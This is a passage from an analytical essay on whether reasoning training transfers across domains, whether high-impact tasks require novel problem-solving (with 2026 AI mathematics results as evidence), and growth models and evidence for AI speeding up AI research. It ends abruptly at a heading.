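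The choice of starting model probably explains much of the disagreement with the more optimistic studies. Hu and colleagues started from a model that had learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek's R1, so it had probably already made the easy gains that almost any training produces in a base model. When they repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model without this background, its performance outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points instead of falling.

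In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a base model with 14 billion parameters on mathematics alone. Its average score on four other reasoning tests rose from 30% to 51%, although two-thirds of that gain came from one planning test on which the base model had scored only 11%. Its average on four tests of skills that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, rose from 46% to 53%.

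Training in reasoning sometimes teaches a method that transfers to other subjects. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained models on mathematics problems and let them write and run short programs while working. The 32-billion-parameter model's average score on three broader tests, covering subjects such as physics, biology and business, rose from 52% to 62%. An untrained model with the same tool scored 47%, which is worse than it did without the tool. The trained model had learned when and how to run a calculation, which is as useful for finding a chemical equilibrium as for solving an equation.

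Open-ended conversation benefits less from training in reasoning. Yin and colleagues found that training on checked mathematics answers raised a model's score on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model judges responses to everyday requests, from 4% to 30%, while training on chat requests raised it to 61%.

### When training harms other skills

Reinforcement learning is less likely to damage other skills than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. Huan and colleagues tried both methods with the same mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions lowered their model's average score on the tests that need little reasoning from 46% to 21%. Reinforcement learning probably does less damage because it strengthens answers the model itself produced, so it changes the model less. The researchers found that fine-tuning shifted the probabilities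 the model gave to possible next words much more than reinforcement learning did.

The order of training matters as well. Yang and colleagues obtained 83% in mathematics and 41% in science when they trained on mathematics first, then science. With the order reversed, the results were about 78% and 25%. Training on harder problems can also weaken other skills. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a mixed set of mathematics problems with a harder one, the AIME score rose from 16% to 22%, but a basic programming score fell from 82% to 73%. Training on all six domains together largely avoided such conflicts and did about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone.

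### Evidence from larger models

Experiments on small open models are good for establishing causes, because researchers can repeat the training and change one thing at a time. They are a weaker guide to frontier systems, because most of them train Qwen models, which respond unusually well to mathematics training, on only a few thousand problems. Leading commercial models have also been trained on nearly every domain that a researcher might treat as new.

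The available results show that transfer persists at larger scales. *SWE-RL* (2025) describes a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that was trained only to fix bugs in real software. The model also improved on five other tests, including mathematics and general knowledge, while a version trained by imitation got worse. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 309 billion parameters that trained on about 120,000 coding tasks and improved in mathematics, general reasoning and other kinds of computer work.

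Even in a 671-billion-parameter model, whether training improves other skills depends on which tasks the model practises. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on 4,417 artificial tasks, such as planning a three-day trip within a budget, improved the model's results on three tests of tool use that it had never practised. Training only on coding and web search did not improve its results on those tests.

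Developers train models on many skills directly rather than relying on transfer alone. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) was trained on 21 environments at once, from mathematics and coding to safety and chat, and its successor, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), was also trained on office work and using a computer terminal. *Maco-RL* (2026) explains that other developers, including DeepSeek, train a separate specialist for each domain and then combine the specialists' abilities in one model. MiMo's developers do this because improving one skill can make others worse, which they call the "see-saw" effect. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes choosing the next training domain partly by how much it would help the others.

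This broad training is only moderate evidence for the "contingent" explanation of the general factor, in which developers have to improve each ability separately. Even if transfer were strong, a company that wanted better office software would probably still train on office tasks, because direct practice usually gives the larger gain.

### Barnett's forecasts

In an early 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett argued that reasoning models would first become superhuman at "pure reasoning tasks", while most paid work would lag behind. These are tasks for which the model's initial training data contain plenty of relevant information and a program or another language model can easily check solutions. Barnett thought that even legal writing and financial modelling might qualify, because good work there is fairly easy to recognise. But he thought most jobs depend on skills that nobody has written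 down in a usable form or whose results are hard to judge.

Barnett gave a roughly 3 in 5 chance that AI would surpass the best mathematicians at proving theorems by the end of 2027. By this he meant a system that could take any mathematical statement, spend up to 30 days looking for a proof or disproof, and be right more often than any individual mathematician. He expected agents that could reliably operate a computer to arrive significantly later.

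The 3 in 5 odds in Barnett's mathematics forecast now look too cautious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The model had also already helped to solve long-standing open problems. Nobody has yet run the contest that Barnett described, and a year remains before his deadline.

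For short computer tasks, the lag he expected was brief. OSWorld-Verified has 369 tasks on a real desktop, such as editing spreadsheets and changing settings. Humans complete 72.4% of them, according to gentic.news. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best system at 90.2%.

Longer tasks are still difficult. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, while its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Both scores include partial credit. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit but only 41.7% when tasks must be fully completed, and Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading for that run. An assistant that finishes about four tasks in ten is not reliable in Barnett's sense, so his predicted order has held so far, although the gap is closing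 quickly.

His expectation that most office work would be hard to check has held up less well, because developers have found ways to make more tasks checkable. For *DeepSeek-V3.2*, an AI agent wrote each artificial task together with a program to verify the solution. For example, an itinerary that satisfies a dozen constraints is difficult to find but easy to verify. For web design, MiMo's developers had a second model score how pages looked and worked, based on videos of them in use. Methods like these extend reinforcement learning to tasks that once seemed to need a human judge, but they reward only what the checker can detect, such as whether a trip stays within its budget, and not whether the traveller would enjoy it.

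## Which high-impact tasks need novel problem-solving

Developers can give a model enough practice to make it better at familiar work, such as planning a trip within a budget or laying out a web page. According to the necessity premise, many tasks with far larger effects require a system to solve problems that are new to it.

### A test for necessity

To test the premise, an assessor can name one outcome, set a deadline and list every known route to it. The assessor then asks whether each route includes a problem that only novel problem-solving by the AI system could get past. Four things might make it unnecessary:

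- Recall, if the system has already learned the solution or a close match to it.
- Brute search, if the system can generate a great many candidate solutions and check each one.
- More copies of the same system, working on the problem at once.
- A human partner who supplies the missing idea.

An outcome does not require novel problem-solving from the AI if at least one route to it avoids unsolved problems. For example, one way to halve measles deaths within ten years is to give more children the effective vaccine that has existed since the 1960s. An AI system could help by planning deliveries and finding families who have missed a dose, which is difficult work but involves no unsolved scientific problem. By contrast, every known route to a drug that cures most cases of pancreatic cancer seems to depend on something that nobody has yet discovered. We can be more confident that an outcome does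 not need novel problem-solving than that it does, because someone may always find a route that nobody had considered.

Brute-force search works when there are few candidates or when each one is very easy to check. A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, and a thief can try them all. A protein made of 200 amino acids, each of 20 possible kinds, has 20²⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10²⁶⁰, so no computer could try more than a tiny fraction of them. Checking is also a problem outside mathematics and programming. For example, finding out whether a drug works can take years of trials.

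Running more copies of a model helps only if a single copy has some chance of succeeding. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 1,000, that chance is 63% for a thousand attempts and 99% for five thousand. When p is zero, it stays zero however many copies are run. In practice, copies of one model also tend to share blind spots, so their attempts are not independent, and somebody still has to recognise the right answer among thousands of wrong ones.

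If a chemist supplies the key idea and an AI system does the rest, the task still needs novel problem-solving, but the AI doesn't have to provide it. This works only where people who can supply the idea exist and have time, and the work can't go much faster than they do.

### The case from scientific research

Scientific research is the strongest example of a high-impact task that needs novel problem-solving. In 2021 Karnofsky developed one of his three kinds of transformative AI, the automation of scientists' work, into an idea he called PASTA, a process for automating scientific and technological advancement. New technologies have driven much of the long-run growth in living standards, and developing them takes people who can solve problems nobody has solved before. Such people are scarce, but a company could run as many copies of an AI system as its computers could support.

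Automating all of science includes automating the novel parts, but we can't infer from this whether a system that automated only the routine parts could have effects of a similar size.

*Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) describes in more detail what hard research demands. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not the Matthew Barnett who made the forecasts about mathematics.) The paper uses "hard tasks" to mean projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project, and attributes four properties to them.

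Hard tasks have a very large search space, because they take many actions and only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences succeed. They are outcome-oriented, because people can describe success but not the steps that lead to it. Barnett and Gillen compare giving someone an exact cake recipe with telling them to bake a cake and work out how. Hard tasks are also novel, so the system must do things it was not trained to do. Novelty ranges from copying training data, through finding Go strategies that nobody had seen, to inventing special relativity from scratch. Finally, hard tasks are diverse, so they require a wide range of skills.

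These properties rule out most of the alternatives in the test. A system can't recall answers to obstacles that nobody foresaw, and there are too many possible solutions to try them all. Extra copies help with the parts of a project that can run in parallel, but Barnett and Gillen argue that a lot of research has to happen in sequence, because each discovery changes what researchers should do next.

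When an AI system works with a human partner, whether it needs novel problem-solving depends on how much help one expects from it. Barnett and Gillen count an AI system as "doing" research only if it makes people obsolete or speeds them up dramatically, for example thirtyfold. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. A thirtyfold speed-up therefore requires AI to do about 97% of the work, which would almost certainly include most of the new thinking. Doubling the pace requires only 50%, which an AI system could reach by cleaning data, writing routine code and searching the literature while people came up with all the ideas. Doubling the pace of the world's scientific progress for decades would have an enormous effect.

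Their examples of large projects also differ in how much novelty they involved. Quantum mechanics needed concepts that no physicist had in 1900. The Human Genome Project developed better methods, but a large part of it consisted of reading three billion chemical letters with techniques biologists already understood, which shows that a historic project can be mostly repetition. Barnett and Gillen accept that AI can be economically useful without being able to do hard tasks, for example by writing fairly simple programs. They argue that such systems could not speed up research dramatically, because they can't design novel experiments, work out theories from data or invent new ways of framing a problem.

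### Problems that AI solved in 2026

When Barnett and Gillen wrote in January 2024, there was little evidence that AI could do much of this, but there is now a great deal from mathematics. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes another problem solved with AI, apparently by a method that was new for problems of its kind. The mathematician Terence Tao suggests in the article that the people who had tried the problem before all made a slight wrong turn at the first move. A new solution can therefore still be fairly close to what people already know.

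In September, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a fluid under an outside force, can break down in a finite time. OpenAI ran 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours, according to *Navier-Stokes provenance dispute, Fields Medalists declaration, AI peer review* (Torres, 2026). That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for a single agent, so the number of copies clearly mattered.

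The same result shows how hard it can be to rule out recall. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether private sessions with OpenAI's coding tool had shaped the proof. Two other mathematicians, Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun, believe their conversations with ChatGPT contributed to a different OpenAI result. If they are right, a model that seemed to solve a new problem had already learned part of the solution, even though nobody had published it.

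#### Yang–Mills theory

Physicists have used Yang–Mills theory since the 1950s to describe the forces between particles, but nobody had proved that its quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI announced a proof in late October 2026. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese report, lists two other results from the same announcement. One settled several linked conjectures in mathematical analysis, and the other disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption in computer science about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. The report says the Yang–Mills proof answers only half of the prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", requires showing that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

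A committee of five outside physicists and mathematicians checked the proof. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that a computer can determine whether such a proof is valid, but not whether it proves the announced theorem. The theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The model had solved the problem, but people had to work out exactly what would count as a solution. Deciding what to prove is also part of research, and it is harder to check by machine. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the proof rests.

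#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and is equivalent to the statement that the number of primes up to x stays within roughly √x of a standard estimate. In August 2026, Anthropic described a result on a related question, which Claude had produced when asked to work on the hypothesis itself. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* pointed out that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis three months later.

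They published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that dozens of people compiled the proof's 17 million lines, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate checking programs accepted it. The proof is correct, and more is known about how it was produced than for most AI results, so we can ask how much of it was new.

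*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the proof, divides the argument into three steps:

1. A weighted count of the primes never rises much more than √x above its expected value, at least over certain long stretches of numbers (for example, from 10,000 to 1,000,000).
2. The hypothesis would fail if a certain function, the zeta function, had a zero to the right of a particular line. Such a zero would push the count above that limit somewhere in those stretches, so there is none.
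3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left of it either.

The second and third steps use well-understood methods, and nearly all the difficulty is in proving the limit on the count.

That part extends an argument the mathematician Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for a simpler version of the problem. Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each point, there can be at most 10 points. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation, so the method did not carry over to the primes.

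*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work at length. In that account, Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a much simpler setting, and he found a comparable setting for the full problem. This led to a way of imitating repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, an established technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed making the chain about √X links long for a sum of length X, or 1,000 links for a sum of length 1,000,000. Alpöge describes dozens of such contributions and reports that Claude was far ahead of him by the end.

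Earlier work supplied most of the components of the claimed proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Some of the earlier work was AI research, since Alpöge's timeline begins with a result OpenAI published on 6 October and ends with the proof on 16 November.

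It is harder to say how much of the work was search, because Alpöge has not said how many approaches failed and the length of the proof is a poor guide. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a group at Anthropic, also working with Claude, rewrote the 17-million-line proof in about 76,000 lines within five days, so most of the original lines were not essential to the argument. But even a short proof can come after thousands of failed attempts.

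The parts of the proof were mostly old, but the way of combining them and several decisive steps were new, as in much of human mathematics. The main account comes from an Anthropic employee describing an Anthropic model, although anyone can inspect the proof. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) can't tell how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill in using AI and how much from better models and more computing power, and suspects some of both. But not every result needed expert guidance. Torres notes that most of the 377 results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt.

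#### From proofs to large effects

These results show that AI can solve problems that recall and blind search would not solve. Few people expected this so soon. In the week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, although Mowshowitz notes that many of them do not update their forecasts often.

The results are weaker evidence about high-impact tasks. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not cure a disease or build a factory, and its direct effect is tiny compared with that of the industrial revolution. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the methods behind such a proof should make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including AI research itself. That could have very large effects, but few other fields have a test as quick and reliable as a proof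 checker.

Some mathematicians also argue that proofs alone are not progress. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) rejected OpenAI's October release, arguing that mathematics should centre on human understanding. This objection matters less for a technology, which can work even if nobody fully understands it.

### Large effects without general reasoning

Specialised models are the clearest counterexamples to the premise. Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned how storms develop from past weather, and it can't discuss a contract or prove a theorem. In November 2026, the news agency AFP reported that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. An extra day allows more people to leave before a storm arrives. Each hurricane is different, but it resembles earlier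 ones closely enough for a model trained on them to predict its path. Better hurricane warnings therefore fail the necessity test, because a model can produce them without general reasoning.

ESM3, a model for designing proteins, is a more complicated case. It represents a protein by its sequence of amino acids, its three-dimensional shape and its biological function. A user supplies some of this information and the model fills in the rest. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, write that researchers can use it to test thousands of variants on a computer in a fraction of the time a laboratory would need. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading language models, and anyone can download it.

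ESM3 can produce proteins that do not exist in nature, which arguably counts as novel problem-solving, although it does not reason in words or take instructions in ordinary language. It is therefore a better counterexample to the claim that large effects require general reasoning than to the claim that they require solving new problems. It also relies on a biologist to decide which protein is worth making and to test it in the laboratory. Most of its effects are still potential, whereas forecasters already use the hurricane model.

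The EU's AI Act shows how a regulator can go wrong by treating generality as a condition for danger. Under the Act, a model can count as posing "systemic risk" only if it is first a general-purpose model. The European Commission's guidelines use two indicators of generality: training on more than 10²³ operations and the ability to generate language. They include language because it allows a model to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which is close to the breadth premise. The smallest ESM3 model used about ten times that much computation, but it does not generate human language. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it, though they judge that it could make some steps towards a biological weapon easier. Other researchers doubt that such tools add much to the risk, but a rule based on general ability would miss the danger even if it were large.

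### Broad automation of ordinary work

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raised a different objection, arguing that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy, not from research. One reason is that research and development accounts for a fairly modest part of past productivity growth, while investment in buildings, machines and other capital accounts for a large part. They also argued that scientists do far more than reason abstractly, since they also have to run equipment and coordinate with colleagues. They expect that by the time AI can do all of a scientist's job, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

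This seriously challenges the view that AI will transform the economy mainly through scientific breakthroughs. Karnofsky's own list also included a more ordinary route, AI that could do the tasks making up most full-time jobs. But research can benefit far more people than those who pay for it, so its share of spending or profits understates its value.

The disagreement depends on how much automated research would speed up growth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that automating ordinary work doubles a country's output once, and that its economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year. If automated research raised growth to 4%, output would take about 36 years to reach twice what it would otherwise have been. At 20% growth, it would take just over four years. Erdil and Barnett's conclusion is persuasive if growth rises to 4%, but much less so if it rises to 20%.

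Ordinary work also involves some novel problem-solving. A plumber in an old house may find pipes that don't match any diagram, and a care worker may have to calm a patient who reacts badly to the usual approach. A system that has seen enough similar cases can probably handle most of these small problems. But a system that failed at one unfamiliar problem a day would still need a person nearby, which would greatly reduce the savings. So broad automation seems to require only a modest level of novel problem-solving, but in a very wide range of situations, along with reliability and, for many jobs, a capable robot.

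### Where the premise holds

The necessity premise claims only that "many" high-impact tasks need these abilities, so the counterexamples limit it but don't refute it. It is most convincing for tasks where nobody knows how to reach the outcome and people are too few or too slow to supply the ideas. It is also fairly convincing for contests with an adaptive opponent. Barnett and Gillen point out that opponents look for the strategies a system has least experience with, so past practice is a poor defence. Attacking a well-defended computer network is one example, although many networks have old weaknesses that can be exploited with known methods.

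| Outcome | Does the AI need novel problem-solving? |
|---|---|
| Unsolved scientific problems at many times the human pace | Yes, because people could not supply enough of the ideas |
| Scientific progress at twice the human pace | Not necessarily, because AI could take over routine work |
| Winning against an opponent who adapts | Usually, unless known methods still work |
| Forecasts and designs in a field with plenty of data | Often not, and a specialised model may be enough |
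| Surveillance of a whole population | Probably not, because most of it is simple work repeated many times |
| Automation of most ordinary jobs | Yes, but mostly for small everyday problems |

A task can stop needing novel problem-solving once someone publishes a solution, because later systems can learn that solution from their training data and recall it. A system's reasoning ability is therefore a better guide to whether it could be the first to do something than to whether it could repeat what has already been done.

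## How better reasoning could speed up AI research

AI research is one of the tasks where being first matters. If AI systems reason well enough to invent new training methods, they can help build successors that reason even better. Yudkowsky (2013) takes this idea from the statistician I. J. Good in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

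Better reasoning could improve AI research, leading to better algorithms and then to even better reasoning. This loop could stall at any step. A team with excellent ideas may not have the computers to test them, and each new improvement may be harder to find than the last.

### Which steps are reasoning

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if its training problems came in order of difficulty. She has to decide whether to test this idea before others, design a comparison in which only the order differs, write the code, train the models, and check whether any difference in their scores could be due to chance. Choosing the hypothesis, designing the experiment and interpreting the results are mostly reasoning. Writing the code involves some reasoning and a lot of routine work. Training the models takes hours or weeks on expensive computers, however well the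 researcher reasons.

Good reasoning can partly make up for a shortage of computers. If a team has enough computers to run 100 experiments a year and one in twenty of its ideas works, it finds five improvements. A team that is twice as good at choosing ideas finds ten with the same computers. But the number of experiments still limits progress, because even a team whose ideas all worked could find no more than 100 improvements a year.

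*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development or high-energy physics, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. AI research is somewhere in between. It needs no clinical trials, but its largest experiments can occupy a big share of a company's computers.

### A growth model

A simple model shows when the loop would speed up and when it would slow down. Let A be the ability of AI systems and E the effort that goes into improving them. Then

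proportional growth of A = k · E^λ · A^(−β)

Here k is a constant that sets the overall speed, λ (lambda) is the return to effort, and β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress, but λ is lower when researchers often duplicate each other's work. If β is 1, the proportional growth from the same effort halves each time A doubles.

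As long as people do the research, effort (E) does not depend on the AI's ability (A), so a team of fixed size makes progress more and more slowly. Progress stays steady only if the team keeps hiring. With λ = 1 and β = 1.25, effort has to grow 1.25 times as fast as ability.

If AI does the research, E grows with A. Replacing E with A makes the right-hand side k · A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The table shows the results for λ = 1 when the first doubling takes a year.

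| | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | The same | 1.19 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 1 year | 4.8 years |
| Total time for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 25 years |

With β = 0.8, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. That is impossible, so something outside the model would have to stop the process earlier. With β = 1.25, progress slows even though AI systems are doing all the research.

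Scarce computers make acceleration less likely. Suppose that research labour and computers for experiments matter equally, so that E is the square root of their product. If AI doubles the labour while the number of computers stays the same, E rises by a factor of only 1.41. The return to extra reasoning is then 0.5 instead of 1, and even with β = 0.8 each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. In practice developers keep buying computers, which makes acceleration more likely.

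### Yudkowsky's case for an explosion

Yudkowsky calls the central issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died out if each neutron led to fewer than one further neutron on average, and grew exponentially if it led to more than one.

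Each neutron in the Chicago reactor produced an average of 1.0006 new neutrons, and the reactor's output doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared only after a delay, and the reaction could not grow without them. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The length of each cycle therefore matters as much as the return. An AI system that improves by rewriting its own software could go through many cycles in the time it takes to build one chip factory.

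Yudkowsky sets out three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. For example, 1,000 units of work might yield an improvement of 6.908 units. Adding that improvement to the original work raises the yield only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", AI contributes to the world's research much as additional people would, and growth speeds up gradually. In an "intelligence explosion", the first system to achieve sustained returns on its own improvement quickly pulls far ahead.

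Yudkowsky bases the case for an intelligence explosion partly on human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take evolution ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that large gains in intelligence do not require exponentially more work. He also argues that human history is a poor guide to what AI could do. People reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in many things but could never use them to enlarge or speed up their own brains, whereas an AI system could do the equivalent.

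The second argument is stronger than the first. Evolution provides only a few data points, and a change that was easy for natural selection may be hard for engineers. Yudkowsky calls his evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified" and accepts that nobody understands well how hard it is to improve a general AI. His argument gives a reason to think that β could be small but no way to estimate it.

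### Thorstad's objections and some replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He doubts that it would then improve itself until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, because that would require extraordinary growth for a long time. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew 2% a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. But in a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

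Thorstad argues that such claims need correspondingly strong evidence, and that a period of fast growth is not enough. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed instead.

He also argues that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount led to less than one. Computer chips followed Moore's law, doubling in capacity about every two years, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Companies kept up the pace only by spending far more on research.

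Thorstad's point about the burden of proof is persuasive against a thousandfold increase in intelligence within months, but less so against more modest acceleration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a century of technological progress could happen in less than ten years, which would be enormously disruptive even if no system became a thousand times more intelligent than a person. Its argument depends mainly on the quantity of research effort. It estimates that each year human research effort grows by about 4%, while the effort that AI systems could supply grows about 25-fold, because companies run more computers and each model becomes cheaper to run. Even steeply diminishing returns might not cancel out an increase of that size. But this estimate extrapolates from a few years of rapid growth, which Thorstad warns against.

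The chip example is also weaker evidence against acceleration than it seems. Over 43 years of Moore's law, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while research productivity fell eighteenfold, or halved about four times. With λ = 1, this implies a β of about 0.2, so progress would have accelerated if research effort had grown in proportion to chip capacity. However, better chips did not design their successors, and λ may be well below 1. Thorstad acknowledges that diminishing productivity concerns what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI might supply. Progress could therefore accelerate despite falling productivity if research effort grew fast enough to compensate.

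### How fast algorithms are improving

Researchers can measure one part of the loop by estimating gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less computing power a developer needs each year to reach the same performance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the gain in training at about threefold a year and cites an informal Anthropic estimate of a further threefold from methods applied after the initial training. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. A training run that costs $90 million today would cost $10 million in two years at the threefold rate, or $2.5 million at the sixfold rate.

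These estimates show that better algorithms contribute a great deal to AI progress. They are less informative about reasoning, because besides having better ideas, a developer can also become more efficient by cleaning its data or running more experiments. Developers' stocks of computers also grew quickly over the same period, so we can't tell from the efficiency figures alone how much progress came from clever researchers and how much from extra experiments.

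### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing test scores for released and unreleased models, employee surveys, and data on staffing and training compute (the computing power used to train models). The team also interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

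The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, possibly because the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

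METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors.) METR's reasons for attributing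 most of the speed-up to AI are also missing. These parts matter most for the feedback loop, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR itself says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

#### What a doubling implies

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

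1. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total.
2. Researchers need computers to test their ideas. If labour and computers matter equally, as in the square-root example above, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed today is higher still, perhaps 10 times.

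Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as fast, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people are often poor judges of their own productivity, and her figure depends heavily on the second step. If labour mattered more than computers, a smaller speed-up would be enough.

Because of METR's assessment, forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers. Previously, even the group member who expected the fastest progress gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

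But one year of faster progress does not establish that λ is greater than β. While AI is taking over a growing share of the work, total research effort rises unusually fast, so progress can speed up even if ideas are getting harder to find so quickly that progress would slow down again afterwards. Forecasts that extend the recent trend are more reliable for the next few months than for the years after AI has taken over most of the work.

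### Anthropic's threshold

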